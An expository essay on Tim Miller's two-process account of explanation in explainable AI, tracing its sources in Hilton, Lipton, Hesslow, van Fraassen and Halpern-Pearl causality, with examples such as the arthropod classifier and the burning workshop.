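# Miller's two-stage account of explanation: selecting causes and transferring them to another person

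## What did Miller say an explanation consists of?

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, described explanation as a process with two stages. Someone works out why an event happened and selects a few of its causes, then conveys them to the person who wants to know. Miller drew this account from more than 200 papers on explanation by philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists, which he surveyed in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). A revised version, Miller (2019), appeared under the same title in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Miller started from how people explain things to each other, whereas much of the research in explainable AI (XAI), which tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people, starts from the system's input features, its internal structure, or the steps that led to an output.

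Machine learning was reviving interest in explanation when Miller wrote. Researchers had worked on the subject decades earlier, for expert systems (programs that reason from hand-written rules), but that work had slowed. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited bids for a new programme. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told bidders that machine-learning models were opaque and that users would want to know why a system did one thing and not another. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a survey of the field, includes five papers from 2014, three from 2015 and a steadily growing number from 2016 on.

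Miller complained that most of this work rested on the researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) described this as the inmates running the asylum, a phrase they borrowed from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had used it about programmers designing for themselves. They also made a rough count of the 23 papers on the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, and judged 17 to be on topic. Of those 17, eleven cited no social science research on explanation, four cited some, one built its algorithm on it, and one they could not classify. Only four had tested their explanations with data from human behaviour.

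The sample is small, and they offered it as an illustration. It also includes an awkward case, a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues on explaining classifiers, which scored zero for its use of social science although Ribeiro's team had run their own experiments on how people judge explanations. DARPA had also considered psychology. Gunning planned for one team to summarise the psychological theories of explanation and turn them into a computational model, and *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes that team's work. But the same plan had eight to twelve teams building explainable systems, which is about the proportion Miller was complaining about.

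### Two processes and a product

The word "explanation" names both an activity and its result. Miller took this point from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and then divided the activity into two stages.

In the cognitive process, a person infers what caused an event, the *explanandum*. Miller calls this inference abductive, which means reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that would best account for it. An event usually has far more causes than anyone wants to hear about, so the person selects a subset, the *explanans*. The product is the explanation that results from this process.

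The social process is the transfer of knowledge from an *explainer* to an *explainee*. It succeeds when the explainee "has enough information to understand the causes of the event". Miller acknowledges that people also explain for other purposes. For example, if a system's designers want its explanations to win trust, persuading users that a decision was right may serve the designers better than giving the true cause. The explainer and explainee then have different goals.

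He also limited his account to "everyday" explanation, by which he meant an answer to a why-question about a particular fact, such as why an event happened or why a system made a certain decision. He included some how-questions, because "how does copper turn green in air?" means the same as "why does copper turn green in air?" He excluded questions such as "how tall is that flagpole?" because the person wants a measurement, not a cause. He covered scientific explanation of general relationships only where everyday explanation depends on it. He also set aside non-causal explanation, such as telling someone what happened or what a speaker meant by a remark. Users lose trust in a system when they cannot make sense of particular things it did, and he thought XAI had to solve that problem first. His account therefore has little to offer a user who only wants to know what a system's answer means.

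The convenient label "two-stage" leaves out part of the paper's account. Miller writes of processes, while the talk of stages comes from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who in 1990 separated diagnosing a cause from presenting it. Miller also included the product of explanation, and in a talk three years after the preprint called explanation "triple-pronged" (Miller 2020, *Explainable AI*).

Later in the survey, Miller complicates the two-stage account further by dividing the cognitive work into three parts. *Causal connection* is finding the causes of the event, which other writers call causal attribution. *Explanation selection* is choosing among those causes. *Explanation evaluation* is judging whether the explanation is good, which the explainee does on receiving it. The cognitive work is therefore split between two people, and the two stages overlap because evaluation can't begin until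 the social process is under way.

Readers have divided Miller's account differently. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), which applies theories of explanation to feedback for students, attributes three processes to Miller: causal, cognitive and social. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) keeps two but assigns the cognitive process to the explainee, who must work out the best cause from what the explainer provides. That conflicts with Miller's text, where the explainer selects causes and conveys them to the explainee. The reading is understandable, though, because evaluation does belong to the explainee, and Miller describes the social process as helping the explainee to identify causes.

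### The arthropod classifier

Miller's running example is an imaginary system that sorts images of arthropods by a few physical features. Entomologists use it on their research data, and it is highly accurate. He gives this simplified model of the categories:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
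| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose a person asks why a system labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle. "Spider" is the *fact*, or what occurred, and "beetle" is the *foil*, an alternative that did not occur but that the person has in mind, often because they expected it. A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between fact and foil.

Neither animal has a stinger, so that feature can't distinguish them. The other four features differ: a spider has eight legs, eight eyes, no compound eyes and no wings, while a beetle has six legs, two eyes, compound eyes and two wings. The explanation agent in Miller's example cites only the legs, saying that the animal in the image has eight, which fits a spider, while a beetle has six. Miller argues that this is enough to answer "why a spider instead of a beetle?" He follows the philosopher Peter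 Lipton in holding that the answer can leave out eyes and wings, whereas a full answer to "why a spider?" would have to list every cause.

The example does not show why the agent should pick legs. The contrast rules out one of the five features, and any of the other four would do. Choosing among them requires another criterion. Miller reviews several, such as people's preference for abnormal causes, but does not say which of them favours legs over eyes.

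His other question is why an image is a fly rather than a beetle. Both have six legs, no stinger, compound eyes and two wings. The only difference is that the fly has five eyes and the beetle has two, so here the contrast alone settles the answer. Having six legs is part of what makes the animal a fly, but it doesn't help someone wondering why it isn't a beetle.

The person then asks why the agent inferred that the spider has eight legs and not six. The agent replies that it counted them, and shows the image with the legs highlighted. The person asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and the agent says that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". The person objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the agent didn't choose "octopus". The agent answers that its function is only to classify arthropods.

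This exchange illustrates the social process. The person picks something out of one answer and asks the reason for it, and each of the four answers draws on a different source: the definitions of the categories, the routine that counts legs, the training data, and the purpose of the system. A designer probably couldn't have prepared that sequence in advance, because each question depends on what the person found puzzling in the previous answer. Miller notes that the agent has to keep track of what it has already told the person, and may also have to work out what the person has inferred without help. One of the replies is partly a picture, which Miller accepts because the social process doesn't require words.

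Miller rightly calls the dialogue idealised, since the person accepts every answer and nobody misunderstands anything. The question about how the agent knows that spiders have eight legs is also at the edge of his chosen scope, because it asks how a general rule was learned. He acknowledged this in his first draft, where he placed the question closer to scientific explanation than to everyday explanation.

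### Why a list of causes is not yet an explanation

Suppose the system had printed only its whole row of findings for the image (legs, stinger, eyes and wings). The person would then have the causes of the label. Miller would call this a causal attribution, which he distinguishes from an explanation. Extracting a causal chain and displaying it, he writes, "is not (necessarily) an explanation". He thought much XAI research in 2017 had stopped at causal attribution, and that this was often the easiest part of the job, assuming an AI system's causes are readily available.

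With the bracketed "necessarily", Miller grants that a person can work out an explanation from a causal chain themselves. But he claims that a lay user cannot do this for most models, however well somebody draws the chain.

If an explanation is a selection of causes, then by definition an unselected list of causes is not an explanation. The claim about lay users could be false, depending on the user and the length of the list. The arthropod system is a poor case for it because its users are entomologists, who could see at once from five features why the animal is not a beetle. Most other people could probably work it out with the table in front of them. The claim looks much stronger when there are hundreds of causes. Miller adds that the extra causes do harm, because irrelevant information tends to weaken the effect of the relevant information beside it.

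### Where the four findings fit

Miller condensed his survey into a few findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know. The June 2017 draft lists three: explanations are contrastive, selected and social. The revised text adds a fourth, that probabilities matter less than causal links. Later papers credit him with different findings. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) repeats the original three. *Empathy in Explanation* (2025) cites Miller among the reviews showing that good explanations are contrastive, selective and causal, but credits more recent work with the argument that they are also social, which was already half of Miller's account.

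People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they are good at selecting one or two causes from a very large number. Miller defined this selection as the cognitive process of explanation.

The finding about probabilities also belongs there, and it applies as much to how the explainee evaluates an explanation as to how the explainer chooses one. In his 2020 talk, Miller gave the example of a patient who has gained weight, feels tired and is nauseous. The doctor considers three separate causes. The patient may have stopped exercising (80% likely), which would explain the weight gain, and she may have mononucleosis (50%), which would explain the tiredness, and a stomach virus (50%), which would explain the nausea. Pregnancy is 15% likely and would explain all three symptoms. If the three separate causes are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%,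 which is higher than the chance of pregnancy. Yet in an experiment with a similar story, which Miller describes in the survey, people preferred the pregnancy explanation.

Statistics alone also make a weak explanation. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. Hearing that most students scored around 50% will not satisfy her. Explaining why most students got that score would be better, and explaining why she did would be better still. Miller holds that a good explanation must be true, or at least likely, but that this is not enough to make it good.

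Miller's finding about the social process is that explanations are social. An explainer fits the explanation to what they believe the other person believes, and the two may then argue about it.

Contrast is harder to assign to one process, because it belongs to both. The explainer uses the difference between fact and foil to select causes, which is cognitive work, but the foil comes from the explainee, who often leaves it unsaid. Suppose somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it shut. If they are wondering why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, it doesn't answer the question, since being hot was an equally good reason to do that. The explainer needs to know which foil the person has in mind before choosing a cause.

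## Where did the division into stages come from?

In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Denis Hilton (1991) described explanation as a two-stage process. People first work out why an event happened, then fit what they found to the question someone asked. Miller kept the two stages but moved the choice of which causes to mention from the second to the first. Philosophers had debated that choice since the nineteenth century.

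### Is the choice of a cause capricious?

John Stuart Mill thought the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it. If a man's foot slips on a ladder and the fall kills him, people call the slip the cause, although his weight was just as necessary. If a stone sinks in a pond, they may cite the earth's attraction or the fact that stone is denser than water. Mill saw no scientific reason to single out one condition, and he called the way people choose "capricious". Miller takes him to mean that selection is essentially arbitrary.

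Mill thought that which condition people call the cause depends on the speaker's purpose. In reply to a critic, he added that people name a condition the hearer may need to be told about. Nobody says that a poisoned man died because he had bodily organs, since everyone knows he had them. But if Faust and Mephistopheles took the same poison, it would make sense to say that Faust died because he had a body, while Mephistopheles survived because he was a spirit. So Mill had already noticed that the contrast and the hearer's knowledge both affect which condition people name. He denied only that they reveal anything about what caused the event.

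The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people choose a cause by comparing the event with what normally happens. Hilton gives the example of a train that would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if there had been no bent rail in the track. If trains normally run at that speed and weight without crashing, the bent rail made the difference, so people call it the cause and treat the speed and weight as background conditions.

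In the 1980s, Germund Hesslow extended the point to any comparison, whether or not it was with the normal case. He argued that people's criteria for choosing a cause can't be arbitrary, because people tend to agree about which one to cite. Miller quotes his line that "what are being selected are essentially questions". Suppose the rail had been bent for a week and slower trains had passed over it safely. If someone asks why this train crashed when yesterday's did not, the answer should cite its speed.

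None of this refutes Mill. The crash has the same causes whichever comparison a person makes, and nothing about those causes singles out the rail. But once someone has fixed the comparison, their selection of a cause is much less arbitrary. Any account of selection therefore has to explain where the comparison comes from.

### The complete account and the part people give

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis also started from the fact that every event has a long and complicated causal history. He argued that explaining an event means providing some information about that history. Miller opens his review of the philosophy by quoting Lewis's description of explaining, in which a person who has such information "tries to convey it to someone else". Having the information and conveying it are roughly Miller's two processes, although Lewis did not present them as stages. Unlike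 Miller, Lewis did not require the information to identify a cause, so on his account a doctor who tells a patient that her illness did not come from an infection has explained a little.

In 1981, Peter Railton imagined an *ideal explanatory text* for every event. It would set out all the causes, the mechanisms that connect them and the laws behind those mechanisms. Nobody writes such a text, which might be endless, but people give one another parts of it. Railton counted a statement as explanatory to the extent that it reduces someone's uncertainty about what the text contains. On this view, the text is the same for everyone, and people differ only in which parts they want.

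Miller quotes an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson that fits Railton's picture well. After a fatal road accident, the physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder to a defect in the brake, and the town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. All four can be right, and in Railton's terms each has given a different part of the same text.

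Bas van Fraassen gave context a larger role. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, he called the term "explains" "radically context-dependent". The name "Cicero" can refer to the same man whoever is speaking, but "I" refers to a different person each time the speaker changes. Van Fraassen thought that "explains", like "I", has to be studied together with the people who use it. In the book's next chapter he analysed a why-question into three parts, ⟨P, X, R⟩:

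- P is the topic, the fact that the person asks about.
- X is the contrast class, which contains P and the alternatives to it.
- R is the relevance relation, which fixes what sort of consideration will count as a reason.

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is true and has relation R to P and X.

Hanson's four experts share a topic (the victim died) and a contrast class (died or survived). They differ over the third part, R, because the physician is looking for a bodily mechanism and the barrister for someone at fault. R also helps with a gap in Miller's arthropod example, where "spider rather than beetle" gave the system no reason to cite the legs instead of the eyes. If the person asking wants a feature she can check without a magnifying glass, legs are the better answer.

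Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on the relevance relation R. If any relation will do, an astrologer can ask why the victim died, insist on an answer about the stars, and receive what van Fraassen would have to call an explanation. Miller avoids this difficulty because he admits only causes as candidates, so context can affect only which cause a person hears about.

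### The act and its product

Van Fraassen also remarked that asserting that Newton's theory explains the tides is different from using the theory to explain them. Earlier philosophers had mostly worked on the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, a theory in this field is usually meant to characterise the structure of scientific explanations. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) lists some of the proposed structures, including sets of sentences closed under logical deduction, statistical models and physical models of spacetime. It also cites Peter Achinstein for the objection that such theories neglect the person who receives the explanation and what made that person need one.

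In the 1960s, Sylvain Bromberger had begun to consider the person receiving the explanation again, by asking what must be true when one person explains something to another. Roughly, the explainer knows the right answer to a question, the other person is stuck on it, and the explainer conveys the answer. Miller draws on a different part of Bromberger's work, his analysis of why-questions. "Why did they do that?" consists of "why" and the yes-or-no question "did they do that?", and it presupposes that they did, which is the explanandum, or the thing to be explained.

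In a 1983 book, Achinstein treated the act of explaining as more basic than the explanation it produces. He held that a person explains something by uttering words with the intention of making it understandable, by giving the audience an answer they can recognise as correct. An explanation can't be defined without mentioning this act, because the same words can be used for other purposes. An engineer who tells an inquiry "The brake was faulty" is explaining an accident, but a driver might say the same words to a judge as an excuse.

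The distinction was familiar by 2006, when Lombrozo drew it in the form that Miller adopted. But Miller departs from Achinstein's order by defining the product as the result of the cognitive process alone. For Miller, an entomologist who has settled on the eight legs has an explanation, even if she never tells anyone.

### Hilton's diagnosis and presentation

Hilton disagreed about the entomologist, at least in 1990. In his article from that year, the one Miller relies on most for the social process, he wrote that the verb "to explain" takes three terms: someone explains something to someone. People speak of *giving* an explanation, but not of giving a perception or a memory. He called the first stage the diagnosis of causality, in which a person determines why the event occurred. He called the second stage explanation presentation, and considered only this stage to be explanation proper.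 It aims to resolve a puzzle in the other person's mind by closing a gap in what they know.

A year later Hilton renamed the stages *hypothesis generation* and *explanation tuning*, terms from his work with Mathes and Trabasso. He worried that laboratory experiments on causal judgement gave people unrealistic tasks, so he studied *New York Times* reports on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after lift-off in January 1986.

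In the first stage, people look for the explanation that is most probably true. A hypothesis may start out incomplete. In the Challenger case, someone might suspect the seals on the booster rockets without knowing what they did, or suspect that something burned through without knowing where. People then add causal links, make the parts more precise, and discard hypotheses that are inconsistent or improbable. Cold weather first came up in the Challenger reports as part of a theory that the blast at lift-off had thrown ice against the shuttle and punctured its skin. When that theory failed, cold weather was dropped too. It later returned in a better theory, in which the cold stiffened the rubber seals and one of them then burned through.

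In the second stage, the explanation must be informative, relevant and clear as well as true. Hilton took these standards from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Someone who asks about the shuttle's design should hear about the faulty seals, while someone who asks about the decision to launch should hear about the cold. Both answers come from the same causal story and are equally likely to be true. If somebody asks why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on an earlier one, the seals are a poor answer, but they are still a cause, and an engineer who accepts the causal story will still redesign them.

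Hilton did not keep the two stages entirely apart. Making a hypothesis more precise belongs to the first stage, where a vague idea develops into a full one, but he also uses it to illustrate the second. "Something about the booster rocket" was very likely to be true but almost useless, so the *Times* kept replacing its explanation with a narrower one, even though each was more likely to be wrong. Hilton treats this as trading probability for informativeness. The *Times* was presumably still finding out what had happened as well as adjusting its answer for readers.

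Better evidence for the distinction comes from experiments that Hilton ran in 1989 with two stories that the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had devised. In one, a man blames his lung cancer on the factory where he works, which has nine times the cancer rate of comparable industries. The participants then learn that he smokes heavily and has a family history of the disease. In the other, a hammer strikes a watch and the watch breaks. The participants then learn that this was a routine test in a watch factory. In both cases the added information made the original explanation seem worse, but in different ways:

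| Judgement after the added information | "The factory caused his cancer" | "The hammer broke the watch" |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for the outcome | less | no less |
| True | less | unchanged |
| Informative and relevant | less | less |
| Good explanation | less | less |

The watch story shows that a cause can become less relevant while people still believe in it. Participants still believed that the hammer broke the watch, but this was no longer worth saying, because hammers strike every watch in that factory and most survive. A fault in the glass became the better explanation. In the cancer story, belief and relevance both fell, so Hilton's results include no case of belief falling while relevance held steady. Participants were also rating explanations that someone else had supplied. Their ratings support two standards for a good explanation, but they don't establish that a person who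 produces one meets the standards in that order.

Hilton argued that the choice among causes depends largely on the question. "Why did the US drop the atom bomb on Japan?" may mean why the US used the bomb when it could have won by conventional means, and the usual answer is that an invasion would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. It may instead mean why the US bombed Japan in 1945 but not North Korea in 1951, and the answer is that in 1945 the US had no nuclear retaliation to fear. Small changes in wording can also affect which cause people cite. In a 1989 study by Ann McGill, people asked why a roommate had chosen chemistry tended to cite something about the roommate, while people explaining their own choice tended to cite something about chemistry. The difference shrank greatly when the question was why "you in particular" chose it.

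### Malle on information and impressions

The psychologist Bertram Malle, who studies how people explain behaviour, made a similar distinction in a 2004 book. Miller reports that Malle separated *information processes*, which people use to devise and assemble an explanation, from *impression management*, which they use to handle the social side of giving it. Malle divided each again by whether the limits come from the type of explanation or the person giving it.

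| | Type of explanation | Person explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Information processes | What an adequate explanation requires, such as the actor's beliefs and desires | What the explainer actually knows |
| Impression management | What this type of explanation can achieve | What the explainer wants to achieve |

Malle and his colleagues used the explainer's knowledge to account for the well-known tendency of people who perform an action to explain it differently from people who watch it. The observer has to infer intentions that the performer already knows.

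Hilton's second stage assumes that the speaker is trying to be helpful, but Malle allowed for other motives. The explainer may want to pass on knowledge or win trust, but may also want to make somebody look irrational, and some types of explanation do this better than others. Miller's remark that a system's designers may care more about persuading users than about giving the true cause describes a motive of the kind Malle allowed for.

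Miller uses Malle's division to organise his survey, with information processes in the section on cognition and impression management in the section on communication. But he begins the section on cognition with two items from the right-hand column: what the explainer knows and what they want to achieve. He writes that people infer the causes and then select some of them according to the goal of the explanation. In Malle's scheme that goal is part of impression management, so selection already depends on the social side, which Miller doesn't cover until the section on communication.

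### What Miller changed

Hilton describes the choice of a cause as "quite orderly, and governed by general rules of discourse". In his account, diagnosis produces a whole causal story, and the explainer selects from it according to what the other person asked and already knows. Miller includes this selection in the cognitive process. After someone has identified the causes, "a subset of these causes is selected as the explanation", and the social process then only transfers the result.

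Miller's account differs substantially from Hilton's. Hilton's first stage has one standard, probable truth, and relevance comes in afterwards. Miller's cognitive process has to meet both standards before the explainer says anything. Miller also treats explanation as a broader activity than Hilton's 1990 article did, because he counts working out the causes as part of explaining rather than a preliminary to it.

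But Miller also includes selection in his discussion of conversation. Following Hilton and Grice, he writes that "the explainer should not explain any causes they think the explainee already knows", and he calls this *epistemic explanation selection*. The explainer is still choosing among causes, and needs some idea of what the other person knows to do so.

One way to reconcile the two passages is to assume that the explainer consults beliefs about the explainee during the cognitive process. Miller's definition allows this, since people may identify causes in relation to a particular foil, and the foil usually comes from the explainee. But the social process then becomes little more than delivery, which is much less than Hilton had in mind. Another way is to assume that selection happens more than once. Miller suggests this in his introduction, where the explainee cares about only a small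 subset of the causes, the explainer selects from within that subset, and the two may then argue about the result. This second reading fits his survey better, although it makes his definition of the social process too narrow.

The difference would matter to anyone building the arthropod classifier. Suppose the person says she can see the eight legs but still wants to know why the animal isn't a beetle. On Hilton's model, the diagnosis stays the same and only the tuning changes, so the system can cite the eight eyes instead. A system built strictly to Miller's definition would have given the legs as its finished explanation, and would have to return to the cognitive process to find another cause. The designer can avoid this by keeping the full list of causes available throughout the conversation.

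## How do people find the causes of an event and choose which to give?

However a designer arranges the choice of which causes to give, someone first has to find the causes. Miller's cognitive process includes both finding and choosing. Suppose a spark lands on sawdust in a workshop and the workshop burns down. The fire needed the oxygen that is always in the air as much as it needed the spark, but almost anyone who explains the fire will mention only the spark.

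### Guessing at a cause and imagining it away

The owner who returns to a burnt workshop knows nothing about a spark, so she has to infer the cause by abduction. In abduction, as the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described it, a person observes a surprising fact C, realises that C would be a matter of course if A were true, and so has a reason to suspect that A is true.

That pattern allows too many explanations. A stray spark would explain the fire, but so would an arsonist or bad wiring, so the owner would have reason to suspect all three. Miller therefore turns to a stricter version by John and Susan Josephson, in which the owner may conclude that A is probably true only if no other hypothesis explains the facts as well. The philosopher Gilbert Harman called this "inference to the best explanation".

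People don't always prefer the most probable explanation. For the tired and nauseous patient, they preferred one cause (pregnancy) to three separate ones. Lombrozo suspected that those participants, who weren't told how common each condition was, had assumed that all were equally common, which would make three at once very unlikely. She ran similar experiments and told some participants how common each disease was. Their preference for a single disease weakened, but they gave it up only when the combination was considerably more likely. It weakened further when she told them the probability of having both diseases, which they had previously had to work out. Some of the preference therefore came from errors in working out that probability, and the rest seems to come from a liking for simple explanations.

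Trying to explain something can also mislead people. Williams and colleagues trained people to sort examples into categories, asking some to explain the categories as they went and others to think aloud. Those who explained did better on examples that fitted the pattern and worse on the exceptions.

Someone who knows how a thing works can test a suspected cause by imagining that it hadn't happened, for example by asking whether the workshop would still have burned if the spark had not landed. Gerstenberg and colleagues used eye tracking to look for this kind of simulation. They showed people two balls colliding, after which one ball went through a gate, just missed it or missed it by a long way, and asked what would have happened without the collision. The participants' eyes followed the path the ball would have taken. Miller cites the experiment as evidence that people run such simulations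 when they judge causes.

An imagined case of this sort is a *counterfactual*, which Miller distinguishes from a foil. In the counterfactual, the cause is missing (no spark), while the foil is a different outcome (the workshop is still standing).

### When does something count as an actual cause?

Asking whether an event would have happened without a particular cause gives the wrong answer when another cause would have produced it anyway. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, but we still want to say that Suzy broke it. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl devised a definition of an *actual cause* that can handle such cases, and Miller recommends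 it to AI researchers.

The definition relies on a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables and the functions that relate them. Factors outside the model set the *exogenous* variables, and the functions determine the *endogenous* ones. For the workshop, S, O and F stand for spark, oxygen and fire, and each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The fire needs both causes, so F = min(S, O). To find out what would have happened without the spark, we set S = 0, regardless of what normally determines it, and recalculate F.

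An event is an actual cause of an outcome, within a given model and set of circumstances, if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** The event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** The outcome would not have happened if the event had been different, possibly with some other variables held fixed.
- **AC3.** The cause contains nothing superfluous. If part of it meets AC1 and AC2 alone, the whole does not count.

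In the workshop, S, O and F are all 1. Setting S to 0 gives min(0, 1) = 0, so there is no fire, and the spark is an actual cause. Setting O to 0 gives min(1, 0) = 0, so the oxygen is also an actual cause. The spark and oxygen together fail AC3, because each meets AC1 and AC2 on its own. Miller calls a set that meets AC1 and AC2 but not AC3 a "sufficient cause". Mill, by contrast, had said that the real cause was the whole set of conditions.

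The definition exists in three versions, which differ over AC2. In his 2015 version, Halpern allows other variables to be held fixed only at the values they actually had. This is enough to identify Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, as a cause of the bottle breaking, provided the model has variables for whose rock hit it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does. The two earlier versions also let us change other facts, for example by supposing that Billy never threw. All three versions agree about a fire that needs two causes. But if lightning and a dropped match could each have burned a forest alone, the earlier versions count each as a cause, while the 2015 version counts only the pair as a cause and each as part of it. Halpern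 concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. *Causes and Explanations* (2013), which presents Halpern and Pearl's original definition, has a forest-fire model that treats oxygen and dry wood as exogenous. Only endogenous variables can be causes, so oxygen and dry wood cannot be causes in this model. Halpern shows that adding a variable can also remove a cause. In the forest where either lightning or the match would have been enough, he adds a variable for "the match burned it without any lightning". When lightning and the match both occur, the lightning is now the only cause on all three versions of the definition. He regards this as a merit, because the variables in a model reflect what its builder cares about. But it means that the modeller does some of the selecting, by choosing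 variables, before anyone has found a cause.

### Why the spark and not the oxygen

If the modeller does include oxygen, it is as much an actual cause as the spark, and the definition offers no way to rank them. Hesslow addressed this by treating what we explain as a difference between objects. His analysis compares an object *a*, which has a property E, with a *reference class* R of objects that lack it. Here *a* is the workshop today, R is the same workshop on other days, and E is being on fire. Oxygen was present on all those days, so it can't explain the difference, but the spark can.

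A different reference class can reverse the answer. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, imagine a place where people regularly strike matches but oxygen is rarely present. If a fire starts there, the explanation is the oxygen.

Lipton stated a similar idea as his *Difference Condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Suppose the workshop burned down but the one next door, with the same air and sawdust, did not. A spark landed only in the first workshop, so the spark meets the condition. The oxygen does not, because both workshops had it. A difference in the colour of their doors would also fail, because it did not cause the fire. Lipton added that the two histories must be largely alike. It would be hard to explain why the workshop burned and a swimming pool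 did not, because the two differ in so many ways.

Lipton and Hesslow disagree about how much an explanation should include. Miller reads Hesslow as saying that the best explanation highlights the most differences. In the spider and beetle example, Hesslow would then prefer an explanation that lists legs, eyes and wings, while Lipton would accept one that mentions only the legs.

Some questions may have no contrast. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber argue that people who ask a plain "why?" are often curious about how something fits into the world and want an unbroken causal chain. For example, an answer to a child who asks why things burn at all should probably mention oxygen.

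Hilton distinguished two reasons for leaving a cause out of an explanation, *discounting* and *backgrounding*. People discount a cause when several possible causes could each account for the event and they learn of a more likely one. If the owner suspects a cigarette and then learns that somebody was using a grinder beside the sawdust, she will think the cigarette less likely to have started the fire. Backgrounding happens when an event needed several causes together. The owner doesn't doubt that the fire needed oxygen, but she doesn't mention it because it was there on every other day as well. The participants in Hilton's watch experiment backgrounded the hammer in the same way. Miller assigns discounting to the process of finding causes and backgrounding to the process of selecting which to give.

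### What people undo and what they cite

Real events have far more than two causes. Hilton drew the causal chain behind a story only a few paragraphs long, and it had more than 20 events and 30 causes. In the story, which came from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Mr Jones goes through a yellow light on his way home and dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. In one version he has taken an unusual route to enjoy the view along the beach, and in another he has taken his normal route but left a bit early.

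Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine belonging to Mr Jones's family and to complete a sentence beginning "If only". In their answers, people who had read about the unusual route changed the route more often than the others did, and people who had read about the early departure more often changed the departure time. Participants tended to change whatever was abnormal, although they did not simply pick the least probable event in the story. A second group, who imagined belonging to the teenager's family, more often changed something the teenager had done.

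Vittorio Girotto and colleagues tested whether control matters more than abnormality. In their story, a Mr Bianchi comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. His choice to stop at a bar for a drink delayed him, as did three events outside his control, such as unusual traffic. Participants overwhelmingly mentally undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. In another experiment, they were less inclined to undo a stop he was forced to make, for example by an asthma attack.

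Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne described a similar character who was delayed by several of his own choices, which included visiting his parents, buying a newspaper and stopping for a burger. Participants were more likely to name a choice as a cause if they considered it inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger.

But people can imagine undoing an event without thinking that it explains what happened. A grieving family may wish that Mr Jones had driven home the usual way without believing that taking the beach road caused his death. If the police asked them for the cause, most would presumably name the drugged driver. Miller places these experiments under finding causes, because people can't imagine away every event and have to choose which to try. He then observes that people seem to use much the same criteria to select which causes to give. Either people apply those criteria twice, or finding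 and selecting are less distinct than he suggests.

Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed the *abnormal conditions model*, based on Hart and Honoré, to explain which causes people cite. In this model, explainers use background knowledge they believe the listener shares to pick out the necessary conditions that were unusual. Every shuttle launches into air containing oxygen, but most have sound seals. Faulty seals are therefore a better explanation of the Challenger explosion than oxygen, even though oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals were only a likely one.

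"Unusual" can mean improper as well as rare. Icard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a receptionist keeps pens for the administrative staff, and professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down a message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They are less inclined to say so if the rules allow professors to take pens. In a variant, assistants never take pens and professors always do, despite the rules, and people still tend to name the professor. Researchers disagree about whether such norms are part of the concept of a cause.

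In 2010, Hilton and colleagues tested how intention affects people's explanations in *opportunity chains*, where one event makes the next possible. Ice on a road causes an accident, and the ice is there because someone deliberately sprayed water on the road, because someone put water there unintentionally, or because of a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation, the unintentional one as worse, and the storm as worst. Similarly, we might say that a man died of something in his dinner, but once we learn that somebody put it there to kill him, we cite the murderer. When two events were of the same kind, such as two natural events, participants had little preference for the more recent one.

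### Necessity, sufficiency and robustness

Other criteria concern how strongly a cause is connected to its effect. Miller describes a beetle whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The temperature is necessary for this growth, but neither mutation is, because the other would have the same effect. Lipton holds that people prefer necessary causes, so they would cite the temperature to explain why this beetle's wings grew longer and another's did not, even if they knew which mutation the beetle had.

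James Woodward, another philosopher, argues that people also prefer a cause that can bring about the effect on its own. If a third mutation lengthened the wings at any temperature, that mutation would be a better explanation than a temperature and a mutation together.

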